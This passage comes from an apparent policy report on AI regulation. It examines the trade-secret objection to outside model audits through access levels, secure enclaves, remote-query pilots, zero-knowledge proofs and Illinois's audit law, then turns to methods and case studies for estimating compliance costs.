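The recipient's process for handling incident reports needs testing as well. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. An agency that plans to receive incident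 reports can send itself an unannounced test report on a Friday night and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

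## Answering the trade-secret objection to outside audits

A company that searches its own records for incidents decides where to look and what to tell the authorities. An outside auditor could check its work, but might need the model's weights, the training data, the company's internal tools and time with its staff. Developers object that this information is valuable and easy to copy. A thief who took the weights from an auditor would have the whole model, and nobody could recall the copy. One page about a training method might save a rival months of work. Customers' conversations contain private information that the customers never agreed to show an auditor. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most evaluators are small nonprofits. They probably can't guard secrets as well as a large developer can.

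The trade-secret objection is that audits would do harm, which is one of the five meanings of "unworkable". How much harm they would do depends on what the auditor has to see.

### What each level of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find |
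|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Failures that the auditor thinks to test for |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token | Further failures, by using those numbers to guide an automated search |
| De facto white-box | The means to run any test on the model's internals, without copying the weights | Hidden abilities that retraining brings out, and what information the model holds internally |
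| White-box | The same, plus the weights themselves | The same |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the company's own test results | Causes of a failure, shortcuts in development, and whether the company acted on what it knew |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for patterns across answers. With access to the model's internal numbers, the auditor can also train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably does not use that information. This is stronger evidence than a few hundred similar answers, though a better program might still detect the user's politics.

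In Casper and colleagues' comparison, the only thing an auditor can do with full access but not with de facto white-box access is copy the weights, and no test on their list requires that. A developer can therefore object to handing over the weights without objecting to tests of the model's internals on its own servers. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design a service that allows all these tests without leaking anything. For example, if an auditor learns that a neuron's activation is 2 and that its product with a certain weight is 0.6, the weight must be 0.3. Enough such pairs would reveal the model's weights.

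While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case for queries. They regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and note that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves. They do not settle when an audit needs deeper access. Queries may be enough to show that a chatbot gives out weapons instructions, but they cannot show whether the developer knew about the problem before release.

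An audit has to protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's, because the developer sees the auditor's queries and could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

### An enclave audit from start to signed result

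A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key each time. It also uses a secret key from the factory to sign a hash of the software it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. An outsider can compare the signed fingerprint with the one they expect, which is a form of the remote attestation that Marino and Lane described as an open problem.

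Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this principle and tried it on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will run them.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image. It creates a public key and a matching secret key, then sends out the public key with a signed fingerprint of the image.
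3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and the fingerprint. If either is wrong, they stop.
4. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the program, so that only this enclave can open them.
5. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in a sealed-off area and calculates one overall score.
6. The enclave signs a statement that links the fingerprint of the model, the fingerprint of the test and the score, and publishes it in a public log.

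In one trial, the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts. A reader of the log could learn that a model with a specific fingerprint had received that score on a specific test, without seeing the model's weights or the test questions.

The design also makes it harder for a company to submit a cautious model for the audit and sell a different one. If the company serves its customers from enclaves too, each enclave compares its loaded model's fingerprint with the audited model's and does not run if they differ. Customers receive a signed statement with each answer, an assurance they do not get from a company that serves them from ordinary machines.

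The prototype was slow because it ran in Amazon's enclaves, which use general-purpose processors and not GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for a GPU without an enclave. A test that required 100,000 tokens of answers would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12 and 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary processor. They give the cost relative to a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. They expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

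The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full version on a GPU scored 58.9%, though other differences in the set-up explain part of the gap. The signed statement can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two are equally safe.

Both parties still have to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues include the software's fingerprint in each signature partly so that people can reject versions with known flaws. The parties could run the same audit on chips from several makers. Anyone faking a score would then have to defeat every maker's chip, but the secrets would be less safe, because breaking one chip would be enough to leak them.

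### Remote queries and Google's pilot

In a remote query system, the auditor writes a test without seeing the model, and the developer checks the test and runs it. The nonprofit OpenMined makes software for this called PySyft. The auditor practises on a dummy version of the model and submits the test code. Both sides read and approve the code, and the system returns only the results they have agreed to release.

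Limits on output protect well against theft of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If an auditor could remove one megabyte of results a day, copying the model would take a million days. But a training recipe might fit in a few kilobytes, so someone also has to read the code and check the output.

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on and running one test took 28 minutes, including little more than one minute of computing. The participants spent the rest of the time on a call together, writing and approving the test. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. No real secrets were at stake, so the pilot could not show whether a company would trust the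 system with them.

Two trials announced in August 2026 did involve real secrets. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, in an enclave on an Nvidia GPU in its own cloud. In the first trial, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, tested the model with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

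The programs that run the model and the test can also contain trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google did not manage this in the pilot, because rewriting Gemini's code to use only open functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted that some of the code would stay closed to inspection.

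Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. In this pilot the cloud company, Google, was also the developer under test, and its own service signed and checked the attestation. AVERI and Singapore therefore had to trust Google at several points. This weakens the audit but poses little risk to Google, whose weights stayed in its own cloud. The pilot is still a good answer to a developer that worries an audit would expose its model.

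But the pilot did not test the hardest part of the objection. Google's weights would also have been safe if the auditors had sent ordinary queries over the internet, and the enclave mainly added secrecy for the auditors' questions. The 2024 and 2026 pilots and Schnabl and colleagues' prototype all used black-box testing, in which auditors prompt a model and assess its answers. A more useful demonstration would let an outsider retrain a commercial model or examine its internal numbers inside an enclave, and then have a hostile team try to extract the weights through the results.

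The approach is also untested at scale. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not their pilot. The largest models run across many chips, and participants in the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. For now, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. NIST, the American standards institute, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards, which might reduce the paperwork.

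### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and neither side has to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that those weights produced it, and anyone with the proof and the commitment can check this. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that proves each layer, or successive stage of the model's calculation, separately and links it to the next by a hash, so many machines can work at once. It reports proof sizes for models that represent each token with up to 768 numbers, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 uses.

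Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. If a 500-question test needed one proof per question, the developer would need about 54 hours to produce the proofs and the auditor would need 20 minutes to check them. The same paper presents a much faster protocol that commits to a run in under six milliseconds, but it replaces the cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how far models can be told apart.

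A developer might also want to prove how it trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of these times are estimates from fitted curves. Frontier models can have more than a trillion parameters, at least 77 times as many as the largest model in the paper.

These proofs protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's question, which the developer must see to run the model on it. They also cannot show that the question was worth asking.

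| Method | Largest model tried | Overhead | Whom the parties must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU | The hardware maker |
| Enclave on a GPU with remote queries (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% according to Nvidia, not measured in the pilot | The chip makers and, in the pilot, Google |
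| Proof of an answer (zkLLM) | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run | No chip maker |
| Proof of training (*zkLLMPoT*) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per challenge, partly estimated | No chip maker |

### Confidentiality terms and embedded evaluators

Auditors need outside-the-box access to interview engineers and judge whether a company took its own warnings seriously. Enclaves cannot replace this work, so developers have to rely on the same protections as other industries. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses and can face penalties for breaking them. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. An AI company could have auditors work in a secure room on its premises and let no files leave the room. American law generally protects a trade secret as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to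 keep it secret, so showing it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement does not end the protection.

Casper and colleagues argue that employees may threaten trade secrets more than auditors do, because rival companies regularly hire employees away. This is a reasonable point about know-how, but an auditor who works for three competitors also learns something about each. A rule could require audit firms to use separate teams for competing clients.

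In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, which lets them observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty.

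Anthropic's choice is evidence against the claim that no developer could accept showing its secrets to an outsider. But Anthropic chose Accenture itself, pays it for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A developer might well accept a partner's staff but still resist an auditor someone else chose.

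OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with its assessors. By then it had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell an auditor less, regardless of the contract's terms. A law that relies on interviews therefore needs to specify which disclosures companies may not punish employees for making to an auditor.

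### Illinois's audits from 2028

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois Senate Bill 315, enacted in 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers; California and New York do not require them. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year, the auditor must examine whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal compliance controls are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

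The audit Illinois requires is mainly a task for someone who reads documents and questions staff, so much of the research on enclaves concerns a kind of audit that the state does not expressly require. An enclave would be useful if an auditor wanted to repeat a safety test that the company claimed to have run. The law entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" to the audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Those materials include the unredacted versions of documents that the company has published. Companies and auditors may still have to argue over whether they ever include the model's weights.

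The Act deals with trade secrets by letting the auditor see more than the public. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

### Who chooses the auditor and what the public reads

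Technical methods answer part of the trade-secret objection. A developer can already let outsiders query a model without risking its weights. Auditors have also kept their questions secret while testing one commercial model, with help from the company under test. Tests of a frontier model's internals that reveal nothing else are still at the design stage. Protecting customers' privacy is partly solved. An auditor could submit a program that counts how often a filter failed on real conversations and returns only the total, but somebody would have to read a sample to check that the program counted correctly. None of the enclave trials used customers' conversations.

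Better cryptography will not settle who picks the auditor. The Illinois law leaves that choice to the developer. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules are stricter than the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September 2026, which calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but is not binding. Whether the Illinois rules would exclude a firm with a joint business group like Accenture's depends on how broadly a court reads "financial interest". Even on a fixed fee, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list, though it would need enough approved auditors.

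Redactions in the published report raise a similar problem. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The developer therefore decides what to remove, and no official has a clear right to check. The legislature could give one state office that right, or require the auditor to certify that each redaction protects a real secret.

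Technology can at least narrow what a developer can plausibly call secret. A signed score from a secure enclave reveals neither the model's weights nor the test questions, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold it. The paper on Google's pilot describes the set-up in detail but gives no scores for Gemini.

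## Estimating what a requirement costs

A developer that lets an auditor in can still object to the bill. To judge that objection, a legislator needs an estimate built up from the work the duty creates, because nobody can check a total that has no list of tasks behind it. The method has five steps:

1. List every task that the text of the rule creates, and who would do it.
2. Separate one-time work, such as writing a first safety plan, from work that recurs every year.
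3. Separate fixed costs from variable ones, which grow with the number of models, customers or requests.
4. Subtract what the firm already does for its own reasons or under another law.
5. Divide the result by a stated base, such as revenue, development cost or the number of models.

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue releases three frontier models a year and becomes subject to a law like SB 53. Its staff's time costs $200 an hour, including benefits and office costs. These figures and the hours in the table are invented.

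| Task | Type | Total hours | Already done | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | One-time, fixed | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Set up incident reporting | One-time, fixed | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Update the framework | Yearly, fixed | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Publish a report with each model | Yearly, variable | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| Report incidents | Yearly, variable | 100 | 0 | 100 |
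| First year | | 3,400 | 2,100 | 1,300 |

The law adds $260,000 in costs in the first year and $100,000 in each later year, or $1.16 million over ten years. Multiplying the first-year cost by ten would give $2.6 million, and failing to subtract the cost of existing work would give $3.56 million.

The choice of base has an even larger effect on how big the cost looks. The first-year cost is 0.026% of the company's revenue, 0.09% of the cost of training three models at $100 million each, and 10% of a $2.6 million budget for safety staff. It comes to about $87,000 per model. An opponent will probably quote the 10% and a sponsor the 0.026%, and both figures are correct. Revenue is the sensible base for judging whether the company can afford the requirement. The safety budget matters if the company would pay for the paperwork by cutting its tests.

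Counting hours leaves out delay, which can cost far more. If a model would earn $1 billion a year, a two-week postponement puts off about $38 million in sales. The company loses all of that only if no customers wait, and the law adds only the delay beyond what the company's own testing would have caused. An opponent who cites delay should therefore say which clause stops the release and for how long. SB 53 requires a report with each new model but no official approval, so it should cause little delay for a company that writes the report while it tests.

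### California's estimate for its privacy rules

California requires a full economic assessment when an agency's regulation would have an impact above $50 million. The requirement doesn't apply to the legislature, so SB 53 could pass without one. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) prepared the nearest official estimate, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, for the California Privacy Protection Agency. It covers privacy rules that require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess the privacy risks of using personal data, and let people opt out of certain automated decisions.

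Their estimate for risk assessments depends heavily on subtracting work that firms already have to do. They concede that a complete assessment typically takes several employees months, but argue that existing law already requires firms to gather most of the information. After talking to people in the industry, they attribute only 120 hours of organising and record-keeping to the new rule. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per firm. Later years cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

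The estimators did not know how many firms would have to do this work, so they averaged the costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law. The result, $207 million for the first year, corresponds to about 58% of the businesses, a share that nobody had proposed as likely.

The whole package came to $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years. Cybersecurity audits made up $2 billion of the first-year cost, and the automated-decision rules $835 million. Quoting $3.5 billion as the cost of regulating AI would overstate the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules by a factor of about four.

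The audit estimates also show why fixed costs are a greater burden on small firms. Behnke and colleagues put a first audit at $56,250 for a business with less than $100 million in revenue and $362,500 for one with more than $1 billion, assuming that neither already uses a recognised security framework. The audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a business with $28 million in revenue, compared with less than 0.04% for one with $1 billion.

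The California Chamber of Commerce asked two consultants to review the assessment. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, found several omissions. Behnke and colleagues had counted only wages, not health insurance, pensions or payroll taxes, which Genest and Williams say add 30% or more. This objection is hard to answer, and correcting the omission would raise the first-year cost by about $1 billion. They also point out that the assessment included the cost of programming an opt-out button but not the cost of staff to make decisions by hand for everyone who used it. That recurring, variable cost could easily exceed the programming cost if many people opt out.

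Behnke and colleagues left out companies with no employees in California, although the rules cover many of them. That is reasonable for a state economist studying the effect on Californian firms, but a legislator who wants to know the total cost of the rules needs to include those companies.

Genest and Williams are much less convincing on innovation. They cite a forecast that AI could raise output by 7%, worth $400 billion a year to California by 2036, and argue that discouraging even a small fraction of it would cost tens of billions. The arithmetic is correct if the fraction is 5% or 10%, but they give no evidence that the rules would discourage that much, and assuming a percentage in this way would make any rule look expensive.

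Genest and Williams did find an apparent error in the benefits. For business losses from data breaches, Behnke and colleagues divided the total growth between 2016 and 2023 by eight to get 66% a year, then compounded that rate into the future. Losses had grown about sixfold in those seven years, but at that rate they would have grown 35-fold. With the corrected rates, Genest and Williams put the state's projected losses from cybercrime at $9.2 billion in 2036 instead of $105.2 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, still shows benefits rising from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037. That is growth of about 69% a year, so the agency seems to have kept the method. A sponsor who claims that a rule will pay for itself should expect opponents to check the benefits as closely as the costs.

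The largest change in the California Privacy Protection Agency's cost estimate came from narrowing the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the May 2025 revisions cut the ten-year estimate from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Among other changes, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, businesses no longer have to document the quality of the data they process, and they can adapt an assessment written for another state's law, such as Colorado's. A cost estimate that lists its tasks helps in negotiating such changes, because each side can see how much dropping a clause would save.

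### Five thousand hours for a federal reporting rule

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies planning very large training runs or computing clusters report to it every quarter. This proposal was separate from its rule on checking cloud customers. Companies would have notified the department by email, then answered questions within 30 days about their security, who held the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. In the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It gave no dollar figure and did not explain how it reached that estimate.

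The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its proposed reporting rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. The estimated 5,000 hours of work a year would come to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five. At $200 an hour, the total is $1 million, a trivial amount for firms that can afford training runs of 10^26 operations. The estimate covers only reporting test results, not running the tests, which is likely to cost much more.

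In January 2024 the department had already sent a compulsory survey on the same subjects to companies it believed were developing such models. It could easily have checked its number by asking them how long their answers took.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that three business groups told the department its figure was much too low. One executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. At $200 an hour, that is roughly nine to twelve times the department's figure for 15 companies. But her company, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, is unlikely ever to train a model that large.

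Rinehart also asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with the Californian and federal rules.

| First-year hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Commerce Department reports | 333, if 15 firms share the work | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

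For California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours and ChatGPT 90 to 250, against the official 120. Rinehart concludes that agencies probably underestimate the burden. He may be right about recurring work, for which all three models gave higher figures than California did. The first-year comparison is weaker. As he describes the task, the models estimated the hours needed to comply, whereas Behnke and colleagues estimated only the hours that the new rule added, which may explain some of the gap. The models' estimates for the federal rule also differed by a factor of four, and nobody has compared their answers with the hours a real firm recorded. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and presents the models' answers as a gut check.

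His dollar totals are too high. Using the official inputs, he values ten years of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion and the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. With the same inputs and his 2% discount rate, the totals should be about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion and $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion, so he seems to have made a tenfold error. His totals for the language models appear to contain the same error. The official cost of the entire package averages about $1 billion a year, so two of its smaller parts cannot cost $22 billion to $35 billion in ten years.

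### The EU's 17% and €31 billion

The claim that the cost of complying with the EU AI Act could reach 17% of a system's development cost comes from a study for the European Commission by CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study assumed a typical system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated full compliance at about €29,000. The 17% figure therefore applies to a fairly small high-risk system whose maker starts with none of the required practices.

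That summer, the Center for Data Innovation used the Commission's figures to reach a much higher estimate. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center is part of ITIF, an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as "pro-industry". Its press release, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, adds that a smaller firm deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

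Much of the disagreement was about whether to count the cost of a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller's €400,000 figure includes such a system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff had left it out because most companies making AI systems already have one, and they called including it "misleading". A survey of AI firms could settle which figure is closer to the truth. Until then, a small start-up can reasonably use Mueller's figure and a maker of medical devices can use the Commission's. The system is also a fixed cost for the firm, so if it costs €300,000, it adds €300,000 to the cost of a firm's only product but €30,000 per product for a firm with ten.

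The total cost for Europe depends mainly on how many systems count as high-risk, as Mueller said. If compliance adds 17% to the cost of high-risk systems and these account for 10% of AI spending, it adds 1.7% to AI spending overall. A rise that small would not easily explain the fall in investment Mueller projected. Even if companies cancelled every high-risk project, investment would fall by only 10%, unless the Act also discouraged projects it barely regulates.

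*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* criticises both the Commission's analysis and the Center's. It covers only costs to individual organisations and leaves costs to the wider economy for later. This order is sensible because the economy-wide figures come from multiplying the firm-level ones by guesses about how many systems the law will cover and how companies will react.

Later industry figures are lower than Mueller's, which put annual costs above €10 billion by 2025. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. Neither figure is a measured cost of complying with the high-risk duties, most of which do not apply yet.

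| Estimate | Who produced it, and for whom | Headline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules | Behnke and colleagues, for the state agency | $3.5 billion in the first year | Benefits on top of wages, out-of-state firms, handling opt-outs |
| Review of that estimate | Genest and Williams, for the state's chamber of commerce | Billions of dollars more | No evidence for the size of the effect on innovation |
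| Reports on large training runs | Commerce Department staff, for their own rule | 5,000 hours a year | Any method or dollar figure |
| Language models as compliance officers | Rinehart, at a free-market think tank | 90 to 580 hours for a first risk assessment | A comparison with hours that firms recorded |
| EU AI Act, 2021 study | CEPS, ICF and Wavestone, for the Commission | Up to 17% of a system's cost | Says little about larger systems |
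| EU AI Act, Center for Data Innovation | Mueller, at a think tank seen as pro-industry | €31 billion over five years | Existing quality systems |

### What it costs to test a model

The paperwork estimates leave out model evaluations, which can cost from a few thousand dollars to several million. The cost of a duty to "test" a model therefore can't be meaningfully estimated until the text or a regulator specifies the kind of test.

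Running an existing question set is one of the cheaper requirements to meet. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, told TechCrunch that running seven standard benchmarks had cost it about $2,770 on OpenAI's o1 and $109 on the older GPT-4o. The o1 run cost more because the model reasons at length before it answers, so it produced about eight times as many tokens, and each token cost more.

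Agent tests, in which a model works through a task with tools, are more expensive. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), led by researchers at Princeton, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 an attempt, but agents often succeed on one try and fail on the next. Running every attempt five times would have cost around $200,000.

Human labor costs more than computing in the most informative tests. To measure how hard the tasks in its HCAST test set were, METR collected 563 attempts by human professionals, which took more than 1,500 hours and would cost more than $150,000 at $100 an hour. The average attempt lasted under three hours. If each had taken a working week, the total would have been about 22,500 hours and over $2 million. The cost of comparing models with people therefore rises roughly in proportion to the length of the tasks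 that models can manage. Skilled attackers are similarly expensive. The 4,720 hours that volunteers spent attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers would have cost $472,000 at the same rate, although Anthropic offered prizes instead of wages.

Uplift trials, which measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous, may be the most expensive of all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with access to language models or with only the internet. About 5% of the group with models finished the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group. With so few successes, a trial of that size could easily miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. If each person were paid $2,500, wages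 alone would exceed $2 million.

The cost per evaluation is also rising because tests stop being useful once models master them. If a question set costs $200,000 to create (the WMDP weapons questions cost more), it costs $10,000 per model if it remains useful for 20 models, but $50,000 if models master it after four. Falling computing prices offset part of this increase but don't reduce the cost of experts.

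These sums are still small compared with the cost of a frontier model. A $2 million trial costs 2% as much as a $100 million training run, but four times as much as a $500,000 project to adapt someone else's model. A legislature could therefore require the original developer to pay for the trial, and require the smaller company only to check whether its changes have weakened the safeguards.

### Forecasts and what firms later spent

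*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, mainly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overstated the total cost for about half of the rules and understated it for only a few.

Supporters of regulation often cite this result, but for ordinary environmental and workplace rules, regulators overestimated the cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, about as often as they underestimated it. Total costs came in low partly because the rules achieved less than planned. Some firms did not comply, and others had less to clean up than regulators thought. If half the AI developers covered by a law ignored it, its total cost would also be about half the forecast.

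Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which left firms free to find the cheapest method. New technology seems to have been an important reason that actual costs were lower. This favours AI rules that set a result, such as a detection rate for watermarks, over rules that prescribe a method. But innovation does not explain every saving. American power companies cut their sulphur dioxide emissions in the 1990s for much less than forecast, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

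Later work has found a weaker pattern. The White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules in 2005 and found that agencies overstated costs only somewhat more often than they understated them.

Regulators greatly underestimated the cost of a financial reporting duty that resembles AI audits more closely than any pollution rule does. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required managers of listed American companies to assess and report on their financial controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that this would cost about $91,000 per company per year. Financial Executives International then surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the surveyed companies were much larger than average, the association represents the executives who had to comply, and the Commission's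 figure excluded the outside auditor's opinion on the controls, which the Act also required. Still, a cost estimate for Illinois's AI audits should include what a cautious auditor will ask for, as well as what the statute requires.

The historical record is hard to interpret because researchers can study only rules that took effect. A legislature is more likely to adopt a rule when forecasters underestimate its cost and to drop it when they overestimate it, so even without systematic forecasting errors, underestimates would tend to be overrepresented among adopted rules. Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. Firms that found a rule cheap may be more willing to share their cost data, and researchers may prefer to write about a famous forecast that turned out wrong.

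Agencies also change rules in response to cost forecasts. California narrowed its rules, which halved its ten-year estimate from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. A researcher who compares the eventual cost with the first figure will probably conclude that the agency grossly exaggerated, so the fair comparison is with the second, which covers the rules it adopted. Businesses must submit information about their first risk assessments by 1 April 2028. If the agency also asked how many hours the work took, it could check its estimate of 120 hours.

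## Weighing who makes the claim: developers' interests and rivals' costs

Most estimates of what an AI rule would cost, and most claims about whether developers could comply with it, come from people with a stake in the rule. Lawmakers who know little about the technology have to ask people who understand it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies that supply this expertise are "not disinterested".

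A developer can gain by exaggerating how hard or how easy a safety requirement is to meet. It may call the requirement impossible to avoid expense or product delays or, if it could comply cheaply while its rivals struggled, call it easy and ask the legislature to impose it on everyone.

### How a rule can help the firms it regulates

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares two ways a large firm can harm its competitors. It can sell below cost until they go out of business, losing money now in the hope of charging higher prices later. Or it can raise their production costs so that they sell less, which lets the large firm raise its price or market share at once, even if no competitor closes. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

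The strategy pays if the large firm's price rises by more than its own average cost. In their model, which has one dominant firm and many small rivals, the price rise at the dominant firm's original output is this share of the increase in the rivals' cost per extra unit:

1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly rivals expand when it rises. If σ is 60%, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 1, the dominant firm can raise its price by 44% of rivals' added cost without losing sales. A screening rule that costs rivals $1 per million tokens would then let it charge 44 cents more, so it profits if the rule costs it less than that. If buyers were twice as sensitive to price, the break-even point would be 29 cents.

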